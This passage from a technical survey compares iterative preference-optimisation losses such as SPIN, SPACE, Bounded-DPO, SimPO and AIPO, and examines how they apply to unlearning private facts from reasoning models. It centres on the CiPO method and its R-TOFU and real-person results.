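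The argument also applies only to pairs with identical texts, because the loss is flat only for those. Two samples will usually differ even when the model's whole distribution matches the dataset's. Identical pairs should be common in unlearning, where a prompt may have just one short counterfactual answer. A model that already gives this answer needs no further update, but a pair with no gradient also can't stop updates on other prompts from undoing the change.

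#### Scoring the two answers separately

The same group had already proposed another repair. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SPACE*, replace the comparison between the two answers with a classification task. If half of a set of texts come from the dataset and half from the current model $\pi_t$, the probability that a given text came from the dataset is

$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{data}}}{\pi_{\mathrm{data}} + \pi_t} = \sigma\left(\log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{data}}}{\pi_t}\right)$$

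SPACE puts the model in training in place of $\pi_{\mathrm{data}}$ and applies the standard classification loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPACE}} = -\log \sigma(r_w) - \log \sigma(-r_l), \qquad r = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}$$

Here $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers. If the two answers are identical, both log-ratios equal the same value $r$. The loss is then 1.39 at $r = 0$ and rises in either direction, reaching 2.25 at $r = 2$ and $r = -2$, so the pair now keeps the answer's probability in place. The loss is also lowest where the model matches the dataset, so a fully solved round does not overshoot as SPIN does at small values of $\lambda$.

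The next table shows average scores on ten benchmarks for Mistral-7B, which started at 48.42. The SimPO row comes from the same loop as SPIN, with every sample treated as the rejected response.

| Loss | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
| SimPO | 49.11 | 49.33 | 48.83 | 48.52 | 49.36 |
| SPACE | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 52.03 | 52.43 |

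SPACE improved every round. SimPO's recovery in the last round depends on a score of 39.40 on one test, MMLU-Pro, where it scored about 30 in every other round. This is probably a misprint for 29.40, which would lower the average to 48.36. SimPO's GSM8K score fell from 41.5 in the second round to 34.4 in the fifth, so dropping the reference model was not enough to make the loop stable.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether SPACE needs fresh samples. Training longer on the first round's samples improved the model at first, but its performance then levelled off below the result of a second round. Drawing three or seven samples for each chosen answer raised the average after the first round by about a point, but this advantage had disappeared by the third round.

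The second term of SPACE's loss is exactly half the NPO loss at $\beta = 1$, with the previous round's model as the reference. The push on a leak falls from 0.50 to 0.02 once the leak's log-probability has dropped by 4, making the leak about 55 times rarer. The next round restores the push. In unlearning, SPACE would therefore suppress a leak by a limited amount each round, and a likely leak might need several rounds.

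T-SPIN is less suitable because, if both $y_l$ and $y_0$ are leaks, its second term raises the probability of the newer one, $y_l$. Once the chosen answer is 55 times likelier than the new leak, the first term lowers the new leak's probability with a weight of only 0.02, while the second raises it with a weight of 0.05 if the two leaks are equally likely. Developers could instead pair the old leaks with the chosen answer, as SPIN does when it keeps earlier pairs.

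#### A different explanation for stalled rounds

Yang, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization*, found that SPIN can stall before it closes the gap between the model's outputs and the dataset's answers. After the first round, the log-probabilities of the outputs hardly changed between rounds and stayed far from those of the dataset's answers. GPT-4o-mini also judged about 30% of the outputs to be at least as good as the dataset's, so SPIN was rejecting many good answers.

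They blame the stall partly on a large initial margin, which would make the gradient weak. This does not fit SPIN's loss, because replacing the reference sets every margin to zero at the start of a round. Wrong labels are a more convincing explanation. Their repair uses a stronger model to decide which answer is better. It also adds trainable noise to the reference model's scores for rejected answers, which strengthens the training update on those pairs. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the new method's win rate against the baseline was 29.4 percentage points higher than its loss rate.

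Relabelling by quality could be harmful in unlearning. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the prompt asks for a review of a recently bought item of clothing. The dataset's answer is that the model can't buy or review clothes, while the model's own answer is a detailed review of an invented blouse. They treat the invented review as the better answer. A judge with similar standards might well prefer a fluent, true answer to a counterfactual one, and so reverse the pairs meant to remove a fact from the model.

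### Errors in the reference model

Replacing the reference model each round weakens the constraint on total change. By Pan and colleagues' formula for a fully solved round, if the distributions of chosen and rejected answers stayed the same, each round would multiply the odds between two answers by the same factor. Five rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ would then have the same effect as one round at $\beta = 0.02$.

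In practice the samples change as well. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) analyse this feedback for IPO in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* and extend the results to DPO. They prove that when updates are aggressive and most samples are on-policy, the model can oscillate forever if preferences form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A). If preferences form a strict, consistent order, the model can instead collapse onto very few answers. Other settings guarantee that the rounds converge. In unlearning, a clean answer always beats a leak, so collapse is the more relevant danger.

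Wrong labels add to the problem, because a model that has learned from them becomes the next baseline. *TPMM-DPO* measures the effect on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model over three rounds. A reward model labelled the pairs, and some labels were then reversed at random. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won against the supervised starting model, as judged by GPT-4.1-nano.

| Labels reversed | Ordinary, round 1 | Ordinary, round 2 | Ordinary, round 3 | Merged reference, round 3 |
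|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 58.9 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 50.1 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 | 46.4 |

Ordinary iterative DPO improved in every round when no preference labels were reversed, but with 10% reversed it peaked in the second round and then declined. The decline was larger on prompts from another dataset, where the win rate fell from 57.4% to 51.1%, barely above the starting model. This pattern supports the view that errors accumulate.

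The repair builds the next reference model by averaging the parameters of all the models so far:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} = \sum_t \alpha_t\, \theta_t$$

Training leaves the old models unchanged and learns only the weights $\alpha_t$, which are positive and sum to one. It adjusts them so that the merged model favours chosen answers over rejected ones. An entropy term stops all the weight from going to a single model. With 10% of labels reversed, learned weights reached 68.4% in the third round, compared with 63.7% for simple averaging and 63.0% for learned weights without the entropy term.

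Merging improved results by 6.9 points even when no labels were reversed, so it does more than cancel out label noise. When half the labels were reversed, and so carried no information about which answer was better, the merged reference brought almost no gain.

A leak detector's mistakes are unlikely to be random. If it flags every answer that mentions Taipei, for instance, the same error will enter every round, and averaging models trained on that error won't remove it. The merged reference also includes older models, which are more likely to leak the private fact. DPO would then give less weight to leaks that have become rarer, much as it does with a fixed reference.

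SimPO avoids this problem because it has no reference model, but errors can still build up in the model's weights. Restarting each round from the initial model, as in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, is the most direct protection, but it would discard the progress of earlier rounds unless their preference pairs stay in the training set.

### Over-suppression

With plain DPO, Pang and colleagues saw the chosen answers lose probability while their margin over the rejected answers grew. Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). It is benign if the probability moves to equally good answers, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

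They showed that preference training can make the preferred answer less likely, even with a single prompt and one-token answers. In each prompt, the model had to say whether it agreed with a statement. When they trained a one-billion-parameter OLMo model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, while "Yes" became much more likely. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but some of that probability moved to harmless variants such as lower-case "yes".

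The reason is how a model represents similar words. Suppose it places them on a single scale from denial to agreement, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. To favour "No" over "Never", training has to move the model's internal state towards agreement. A shift of one unit changes the scores of the three words by −2, −1 and +1. "No" gains on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains the most. Real models use thousands of dimensions, but the same thing can happen when the two answers share most of their meaning.

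For longer answers, Razin and colleagues measure this overlap with a score called CHES:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

Here $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the internal vectors from which the model predicts each token of the chosen and rejected answers. A higher score means the model represents the two answers more similarly. In the experiments, the pairs with the highest scores contributed most to displacement, and other similarity measures did not reliably identify these pairs.

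The same effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on the benchmark SORRY-Bench fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with the highest CHES scores prevented the drop and worked better than adding a likelihood term.

SPIN shows the same warning sign. Wang and colleagues found that during its first round, the log-ratio of the chosen answers fell, but the margin grew because the log-ratio of the rejected answers fell faster. Under SPACE, the log-ratio of the chosen answers rose.

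In unlearning, a counterfactual answer is often a near-copy of the leak with one name changed. Any words before the name are identical in both answers and cancel exactly in the DPO loss, so the update can concentrate on the fact itself. But if the model represents the two names similarly, displacement could occur, and training might raise the probability of a third name instead of the chosen one. That would be harmless if the third name were unrelated, but not if it were a variant spelling of the true one.

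#### Limiting the push on the rejected answer

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, trace the problem to the rejected answer's term in the DPO loss, which can make the margin grow without limit on its own. Their repair, Bounded-DPO, replaces $\pi(y_l \mid x)$ in the loss with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}(y_l \mid x) = \lambda\,\pi(y_l \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

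With $\lambda = 0.5$, this value is always at least half the reference probability. At $\beta = 0.1$, reducing the rejected answer's probability to zero therefore adds less than 0.07 to the margin, and any further increase has to come from the chosen answer.

The bound also limits how far the chosen answer's probability can fall. If training starts at the reference model and the loss on a pair never increases, the margin stays at or above zero. The chosen answer's probability ratio is then at least as large as the mixture's, which is at least $1-\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the chosen answer therefore keeps at least half of its original probability. The proof covers a single pair, and Cho and colleagues did not test the method in iterative training. If every round replaces the reference, the guaranteed minimum at $\lambda = 0.5$ halves each round, falling to 1/32 of the original probability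 after five rounds.

Their measurements favour the bound, although they ran each configuration only once:

| Method | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO with likelihood term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

In a longer run on a small sample of the data, ordinary DPO lowered the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected answers. Adding the likelihood term pushed the chosen answers' probabilities towards 1 and moved the model far from its reference. Bounded-DPO also raised the chosen answers' probabilities, but with little drift. Cho and colleagues calculate that at $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a likelihood term summed over tokens pushes the chosen answer up at least ten times as hard as DPO does. Pang and colleagues divided their likelihood term by the answer's length,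 so for a 20-token answer its push would start out equal to DPO's.

The bound can limit unlearning. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the extra factor on the rejected answer's gradient starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.09 once the answer is ten times rarer than under the reference. A leak that was originally very common could therefore remain too likely. Replacing the reference raises the factor again, but leaves only the weaker guarantee for the chosen answer.

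*PrefPI* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training robots to move in ways that people prefer, uses a similar limit in an iterative setting. Its iterative DPO baseline is for diffusion models, which generate movements by gradually removing noise, so it uses the error in removing noise in place of the negative log-probability. The unmodified baseline was unstable because it could lower the loss by getting worse at the rejected movements without getting better at the preferred ones.

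They therefore let the increase in error on a rejected movement count towards the margin only up to 0.02, and penalised any increase beyond that, whereas Bounded-DPO only removes the reward for further suppression. Rho and colleagues report that training became substantially more stable, but they introduced the cap along with other changes, such as limits on gradient size and averaging of the model's weights, and don't report its effect alone. The cap applies to the DPO baseline, not to PrefPI itself, which trains on preferred movements without a DPO loss.

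A model can improve even as the log-probability of the chosen answers falls. In the iterative training experiments in *AIPO* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), one version of the loss lowered the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected answers while benchmark scores improved. Whether the fall is harmful depends on which outputs become more likely instead, and checking that requires fresh samples from the model.

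### Longer answers and near-identical pairs

Shen and colleagues focused mainly on answers that grow longer from round to round. After one round of DPO on its own answers, a Mistral model's replies averaged 2,198 characters, compared with 1,623 after training on answers from other models. More rounds made the replies even longer.

They suspect that near-identical pairs are part of the cause. On a standard measure of sentence similarity, chosen and rejected answers scored 0.86 when the model wrote both, and 0.64 when they came from other models. The average log-probabilities of the model's own chosen and rejected answers were also close, at −107.8 and −110.4. When answers are this similar, a reward model has little basis for ranking them, and a small preference for length can decide many of the labels. This explanation is plausible, but the measurements don't prove it.

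Their loss, AIPO, changes how much DPO counts the reference model's own preference. Let $s$ be the log-ratio of the chosen to the rejected answer under the current model, and $s_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the same quantity under the reference. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AIPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[s - (1+\alpha)\,s_{\mathrm{ref}}\right]\right) - \lambda\,\frac{\log \pi(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

At $\alpha = 0$, the first term is ordinary DPO. A positive $\alpha$ gives more weight to pairs where the reference model assigns the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one, and less weight to pairs where it assigns a lower one. Longer answers usually have lower total log-probabilities, so pairs with a shorter chosen answer also tend to get more weight. The second term is a likelihood term.

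For answers of a given length, AIPO scored higher than the other losses tested. With Llama-3-8B, it reached a length-adjusted win rate of 46.2% on AlpacaEval 2, with answers averaging 1,977 characters. SPPO, another iterative method, reached 38.8% with answers averaging 2,066 characters. SimPO's scores rose quickly over the rounds, but its answers became much longer than those of the other methods, even though its loss averages over length.

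AIPO would be a poor choice for unlearning because it would train least on the facts that the model is most likely to reveal. The reference model initially assigns the private fact a higher probability than the preferred response, and AIPO gives less weight to pairs that the reference model ranks opposite to the label. In the Wei-Jun Chen pair, $s_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is −10 at the start. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the pair's initial weight would be 0.27 instead of 0.50.

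Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, address length more directly. They add 0.02 to the DPO margin for each token by which the chosen answer is longer than the rejected one, and subtract 0.02 for each token by which it is shorter. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer, the pair starts with a margin of 2, and its weight is 0.12 instead of 0.50. If it is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.88.

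The starting model had 7 billion parameters, and its answers averaged 1,376 characters. After three rounds of ordinary iterative DPO, the average was about 5,600, and the answers contained meaningless repetition. The model won 57.6% of comparisons with GPT-4, but only 45.5% after adjustment for length. With the length penalty, answers averaged 2,045 characters, and the win rate was 50.3% before adjustment and 50.5% after.

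Even with the length penalty, the model's GSM8K score fell from 73.7 after the first round to 65.8 after the third. A run that controls length still needs checks that the model keeps its other abilities.

Later papers have changed other parts of the loop, such as how to choose the final checkpoint or the reference model. TPMM-DPO reports that with ordinary iterative DPO, the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4.1-nano fell from 28.7% in the second round to 23.4% in the third. With a merged reference model, the third-round win rate was 38.8%, without an explicit length penalty.

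Length may be less of a problem in unlearning, because a leak detector does not directly reward long answers. It could still favour them unintentionally, for example if it misses leaked facts in long replies.

### Signs to watch during training

For comparison, *DRIFT* (2025), a method that learns from dissatisfied users, shows a healthy pattern over two rounds with a 14-billion-parameter model. The loss settles smoothly, and the reward ($\beta$ times the log-ratio to the reference model) rises for chosen answers and falls for rejected ones.

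If the reference changes every round, this reward resets to zero each time. If a chosen answer loses 3 units of log-probability in each of five rounds, the training chart never shows a drop larger than 3, but the answer ends up about three million times less likely than at the start. Developers should therefore also compare each round with the original model.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to check or change |
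|---|---|---|
| Many samples are identical to the chosen answer, and their DPO loss stays at 0.69 | Vanishing gap | Stop if tests on fresh samples are good; otherwise try SPACE's loss |
| Outputs barely change between rounds but remain far from the chosen answers | Stalled training, possibly from wrong labels | Inspect the rejected answers for good ones |
| Test scores fall while the margin keeps growing | Errors carried over by the reference model | Return to an earlier round, check the labels or merge reference models |
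| Chosen and rejected answers both lose probability | Over-suppression | Sample to see what has become likelier; remove the most similar pairs or bound the rejected term |
| Answers get longer each round, and the raw win rate pulls ahead of the length-adjusted one | A scorer that favours length | Add a length penalty or correct the scorer |
| Scores fall on tasks outside the training prompts | Damage to other abilities | Add retain-set data or use fewer rounds |

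## Removing private facts from a reasoning model

CiPO (counterfactual unlearning through iterative preference optimisation) removes facts from a model using the loop in which the chosen answer stays fixed. Li and colleagues published it in April 2026 for reasoning models, where a fact has to be removed from both the final answer and the trace that leads to it. The model writes the chosen answers itself, with the facts changed.

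### Why traces leak

Most unlearning methods were designed for models that only give answers, so they put little or no direct training pressure on the reasoning trace. In *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested an older method, RMU, which pushes a model's internal vectors on forget-set text towards random ones. RMU reduced an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, from 61.8% to 30.7%, not far above guessing. But 19.7% of the model's traces still gave relevant facts, ruled out wrong options or pointed to the right one. Forcing the model to begin with an empty reasoning section lowered this only to 18.9%, and penalising words such as "wait" lowered it only to 19.6%.

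A reasoning trace that leaks a private fact can also lead the model back to the answer. On a 1% forget set, Yoon and colleagues found that gradient ascent on the traces alone scored 0.57 for answer forgetting, compared with 0.37 for gradient ascent on the answers alone. On a 10% forget set the order reversed (0.33 for traces, 0.58 for answers), so suppressing the trace does not reliably remove the answer.

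Two kinds of method designed for reasoning models serve as CiPO's main baselines. R²MU, from Wang and colleagues, extends RMU to the traces. It splits each forget text into $N$ segments, has the model write a trace $r_i$ for each, and adds the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{unthink}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert M(r_i) - c\,u \rVert^2$$

where $M(r_i)$ is the model's internal representation of the trace, $u$ a random vector and $c$ a scale. Another term keeps the representations of mathematics traces where they were. On WMDP, R²MU cut leaking traces to 1.0%, and accuracy on the mathematics test MATH-500 only slipped from 86.0% to 84.2%. Without the mathematics term, it fell to zero.

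*REDaCT* reports that models trained with R²MU produced incoherent text on 95–100% of forget prompts from R-TOFU, the reasoning version of TOFU, possibly because a random vector does not specify what the model should write instead. Such models can still score well on mathematics, because the damage can be concentrated on the forgotten topic.

The other baselines are three kinds of refusal from Yoon and colleagues. The answer refusal, already described, changes only the final answer. A direct refusal replaces both the trace and the answer with "I don't know". A reasoned refusal has a full trace of reasoning about the question, which reaches no answer and ends with an admission of uncertainty.

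### How the model writes its own substitute

CiPO uses a counterfactual instead of a refusal, and the original model writes it in two steps. The model first receives the question and the true answer, with instructions to write a plausible wrong answer that changes every fact, is not longer than the true answer and does not hint at it. A second prompt then presents the wrong answer as true, with instructions to reason confidently towards it.

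Li and colleagues give two reasons for not using a stronger model. The text matches the target model's own style, so learning it should disturb the model less, and no outside model's knowledge gets mixed in.

They describe the goal in causal terms: given the question, neither the trace nor the answer should depend on the forget set. The counterfactual only approximates this, because its prompt contains the true answer and an instruction to give a different one. The counterfactual therefore still depends on the fact it is meant to hide.

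### The warm-up and the rounds

Training starts with a few epochs of supervised fine-tuning on the counterfactuals. When Li and colleagues started with preference training instead, the margins stayed small and the KL divergence was hard to control. They attribute this to the similarity between the counterfactuals and the original outputs.

After the warm-up, each epoch is one round. The current model answers every forget prompt, and its complete output, trace and answer together, becomes the rejected answer. The counterfactual trace and answer are always the chosen one. With $y_c$ for the counterfactual and $y_{t-1}$ for the fresh output, the full loss in epoch $t$ is

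$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\mathbb{1}(t>T)\,\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\pi(y_c \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_{t-1}|}\log\pi(y_{t-1} \mid x) - \gamma\right) - \alpha\log\pi(y_c \mid x) + \omega\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}}$$

The first term is SimPO, which the indicator $\mathbb{1}(t>T)$ switches on after the $T$ warm-up epochs. The second is the likelihood term, and the third protects the retain set. In the paper's general recipe, the retain loss is either supervised training on retained examples or a KL penalty for changing the model's predictions on them.

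Li and colleagues set $\alpha = \omega = 1$ but give no $\beta$ or $\gamma$ in their listed settings. The number of preference rounds is also unclear. They train for five epochs with a warm-up of three or five. Their pseudocode implies that the five epochs include the warm-up, which would leave two rounds after a three-epoch warm-up and none after a five-epoch one. The five epochs may instead count only the preference rounds.

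### The Taipei author, from input to output

In R-TOFU, the question about the author born in Taipei has both a reasoning trace and an answer. The trace contains the phrase "Wei-Jun Chen comes to mind", followed by his genre (sustainability), two of his books and an award. The answer then gives his name.

The first prompt changes the answer to name Shun-Lin Kao. The second prompt produces a trace with almost the same structure, in which Shun-Lin Kao comes to mind, his birth date matches, and he turns out to write about leadership. This trace also includes two invented book titles that were not requested.

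During the warm-up, the model learns to produce the Kao trace and answer. The paper does not print the outputs from later rounds, but the algorithm determines how they enter the loss. Suppose the model still names Wei-Jun Chen in round 1. CiPO uses this output as the rejected answer and the Kao text as the chosen one. In round 2, the trace might still mention Chen even though the final answer is Kao, and CiPO rejects the whole output. In round 3, the trace and answer might both name only Kao. CiPO rejects this output too, because it never checks for leaks. The SimPO gradient vanishes only if the output matches the chosen text exactly.

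SimPO divides log-probability by output length, so in a long trace, a change in the name's probability has little effect on the pair's gradient weight. Suppose both outputs have 300 tokens, with $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$. One unit of log-probability moves the margin by only $2/300$, or about 0.007. If the two texts differ only in the name, and the model favours the true one by 10 units, the gradient weight is 0.74. If training reverses this, so that the model favours the false name by 30 units, the weight is still 0.69. For the 20-token answers in the earlier example, the same change reduced the weight from 0.88 to 0.12.

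With long traces, SimPO therefore trains the model almost as strongly after the name has changed. The weight only falls to one half when the chosen text is favoured by 150 units in total, and most of this has to come from the wording of the rest of the trace. This would explain the small margins, and it means that much of the training acts on text unrelated to the private fact.

### Results on invented authors

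Yoon and colleagues wanted realistic reasoning traces for R-TOFU, so they had GPT-4o rewrite each TOFU question to be about a real author. They then collected DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on the rewritten questions and had GPT-4o adapt that reasoning to the invented answers.

The benchmark has three main scores, each from 0 to 1. Answer forgetting is calculated from the new answer's word overlap with the true answer, its similarity to the model's answer before unlearning, and whether it implies the true answer. Trace forgetting compares individual reasoning steps and adds a language model's judgement. Utility scores the model's answers about retained authors, real authors and general facts. Each table cell gives results for the 1%, 5% and 10% forget sets, and the last column shows accuracy on GSM8K.

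| Method | Answer forgetting | Trace forgetting | Utility | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.12 / 0.13 / 0.14 | 0.06 / 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.72 / 0.72 / 0.72 | 0.62 / 0.62 / 0.62 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.83 / 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.69 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.34 / 0 / 0 | 0 / – / – |
| NPO | 0.35 / 0.43 / 0.29 | 0.41 / 0.39 / 0.31 | 0.65 / 0.56 / 0.63 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Direct refusal | 0.93 / 0.95 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 / 0.91 | 0.21 / 0.13 / 0.11 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
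| Answer refusal | 0.93 / 0.92 / 0.90 | 0.25 / 0.07 / 0.09 | 0.54 / 0.35 / 0.23 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Reasoned refusal | 0.74 / 0.67 / 0.40 | 0.57 / 0.50 / 0.31 | 0.49 / 0.47 / 0.61 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| R²MU | 0.49 / 0.41 / 0.51 | 0.46 / 0.45 / 0.57 | 0.60 / 0.56 / 0.52 | 0.49 / 0.57 / 0.57 |
| CiPO | 0.55 / 0.52 / 0.55 | 0.55 / 0.61 / 0.45 | 0.67 / 0.63 / 0.66 | 0.56 / 0.61 / 0.59 |

CiPO's strength is its balance between forgetting and utility. It has the highest utility of any unlearning method at every size, but only moderate forgetting scores. Reasoned refusals remove more answers at 1% and 5%, and R²MU removes more of the traces at 10%.

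The forgetting scores probably understate what CiPO achieves, because a successful counterfactual still shares most of its words with the true answer. If the model answers the Taipei question with the printed sentence that names Kao, 15 of the 18 words match the true answer (counting each name as three words). With a similarity of, say, 0.8 and no implication of the true answer, the combined score would be 0.25, even though the fact is gone. A refusal or gibberish would score much higher. Even the original DeepSeek model, which had never seen these authors, gave answers with a word overlap of 0.40 with the true ones. A model trained without the data would therefore not get a perfect forgetting score.

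*REDaCT* rejects the benchmark's original forgetting scores as potentially misleading and instead uses a language model to check for the facts. R²MU scores 100% on forgetting the answers by this measure, but almost entirely because the model writes incoherent text. Neither kind of score means much without a check on what the model now writes.

#### Doubts about the baselines

The 0% scores that make CiPO look like the decisive winner on GSM8K are suspicious. Li and colleagues found that the benchmark's public starting model had already collapsed, with 0% on GSM8K and 23.6% on MMLU, so they trained their own, which scored 61.7% and 51.9%. They state that they used it in all later experiments. Yet NPO and all three refusal methods score 0% on GSM8K and between 23.3% and 23.7% on MMLU, almost exactly like the collapsed model, even though NPO's utility score of 0.65 is close to the starting value.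 These runs may have started from the public model by mistake, or the methods may all have caused the same collapse. Either way, only the comparison between CiPO and R²MU is informative about reasoning ability.

The refusal results also depend heavily on the training set-up. For direct refusals at 10%, Li and colleagues report answer forgetting of 0.96 and utility of 0.11, while Yoon and colleagues had reported 0.25 and 0.71. Forgetting was almost complete in one run and very limited in the other, so neither is a good estimate of the best balance between forgetting and utility that refusals can reach. R²MU has a similar problem because its paper gives no concrete hyperparameters, so Li and colleagues had to rely on the released code.

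### Results on real people

Facts a model learned in its original training may be harder to remove than facts about invented authors from a recent fine-tuning run. For a second test, Li and colleagues used a dataset with 20 questions about each of 2,492 people. They kept 260 questions that the unmodified 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, based on Llama, had answered correctly in two separate samples, and split them equally into a forget set and a retain set. They call the information private, but the example they print, Daniel Defoe's birth date, is public knowledge.

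They repeated the experiment on a DeepSeek model based on Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o judged the answers and rated how much each reasoning trace revealed, from 0 to 1. A dash means the model no longer produced a trace.

| Method | Forget accuracy, Llama | Trace leakage, Llama | Retain accuracy, Llama | Forget accuracy, Qwen3 | Trace leakage, Qwen3 | Retain accuracy, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.800 | 0.795 | 0.791 | 0.822 | 0.871 | 0.778 |
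| NPO | 0.372 | – | 0.230 | 0.395 | – | 0.474 |
| Direct refusal | 0.264 | 0.249 | 0.393 | 0.039 | 0.064 | 0.059 |
| Answer refusal | 0.054 | 0.635 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.848 | 0.296 |
| Reasoned refusal | 0.550 | 0.526 | 0.496 | 0.007 | 0.419 | 0.000 |
| R²MU | 0.349 | 0.454 | 0.704 | 0.248 | – | 0.259 |
| CiPO | 0.318 | 0.445 | 0.815 | 0.341 | 0.475 | 0.741 |

The paper's abstract describes CiPO as "completely removing knowledge" from traces and answers. But in this test, the Llama-based model still answered about a third of the forget questions correctly, which is two-fifths of the share it answered correctly before CiPO. Trace leakage fell by less than half. The results of the replication on Qwen3 were similar.

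Some of the remaining correct answers may be guesses. In the Defoe example, the original model's trace alternates between 1620, 1660 and 1670 before ending on 1660, the correct year. A model that had retained only his century could occasionally guess the year correctly too. But without a comparison model that never learned these facts, there is no way to tell how many answers are guesses.

CiPO's stronger result is retention. Retain accuracy rose from 0.791 to 0.815, but this is a difference of only about three questions and is best read as no change. The Llama-based model forgot about equally well with CiPO and R²MU, within about four questions, but it answered about 14 more retain questions correctly with CiPO. With R²MU, Qwen3 lost its reasoning traces and most of the knowledge it was meant to retain, while with CiPO it lost about five correct retain answers. Models trained with the refusal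 methods often refused retain questions too, and Qwen3 trained on reasoned refusals answered none of them correctly.

### What happens without each part

Li and colleagues removed parts of CiPO one at a time on the 1% forget set, which has 40 questions about two authors:

- After the warm-up alone, utility was high but the model had forgotten almost nothing.
- Without the warm-up, utility and answer forgetting dropped substantially.
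- Without SimPO, the forgetting scores fell further than in any other test.
- Without the likelihood term, utility and answer forgetting suffered most.
- With a fixed set of rejected outputs in place of regenerated ones, unlearning became substantially worse.

The last result is the paper's most direct evidence that the loop itself matters. The paper attributes it to regenerated outputs staying close to what the model currently produces, so that new leaks keep turning up during training. The result comes from a single small forget set, and the paper does not specify which model wrote the fixed outputs.

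#### Why regenerating the outputs might help

This result is surprising because Pan and colleagues proved that rejecting every fresh output is nearly the same as supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers. If their theorem applied to CiPO, SimPO should add little, and the source of the rejected outputs should matter mainly because bad ones could do harm. But the theorem makes three assumptions that CiPO might break. The rest of this subsection is inferred from the formulas, assuming typical SimPO settings, and Li and colleagues did not test it.

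The theorem's assumption of a **small $\beta$** roughly holds. SimPO usually sets $\beta$ to between 2.0 and 2.5, far above the theorem's values near 0.1, but it divides $\beta$ by the length of the output, which leaves about 0.007 for a 300-token trace. The gradient weights therefore differ little between outputs of similar quality, and near-constant weights are enough for the pushes on fresh samples to cancel.

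The division by length does leave something behind. For fresh samples with equal weights, the average push is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\nabla\log\pi(y \mid x)\right] = \nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\right]$$

Training lowers this expectation, which makes longer outputs more likely. That could help explain why SimPO's answers got longer in Shen and colleagues' experiments, but the effect isn't specific to leaks.

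SimPO has no reference model, so the theorem's KL penalty disappears and the retain loss has to limit how far the model changes instead. This leaves the model freer to change, but it doesn't favour regenerated outputs over fixed ones.

**Fresh samples at every update.** CiPO breaks this assumption more clearly than any other, because it samples only once per round. As in SPIN, the downward push therefore stops cancelling after the first update. If the model leaked at the start of the round, training pushes that leak down directly. The cancellation also requires random sampling, and the listed settings don't include a temperature for the training rounds. If the model always wrote its single most likely output, there would be no other samples to balance the push.

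Fixed outputs are even more outdated, so training against them should push harder still. But it pushes against wordings the model may have stopped using, while probability moves to other wordings that leak the private facts.

Old traces also weaken the push on the counterfactual. Suppose training has lowered an old trace to an average log-probability of −2.0 per token, while the counterfactual and the model's current output are both at −0.2. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, a pair with the old trace has a weight of 0.07, and a pair with the current output has a weight of 0.73. SimPO multiplies both halves of the update by this weight, so regenerating the outputs makes the upward push on the counterfactual about ten times stronger. Part of the benefit may come from this stronger push, which would fit the theorem's main conclusion that the chosen answers matter most.

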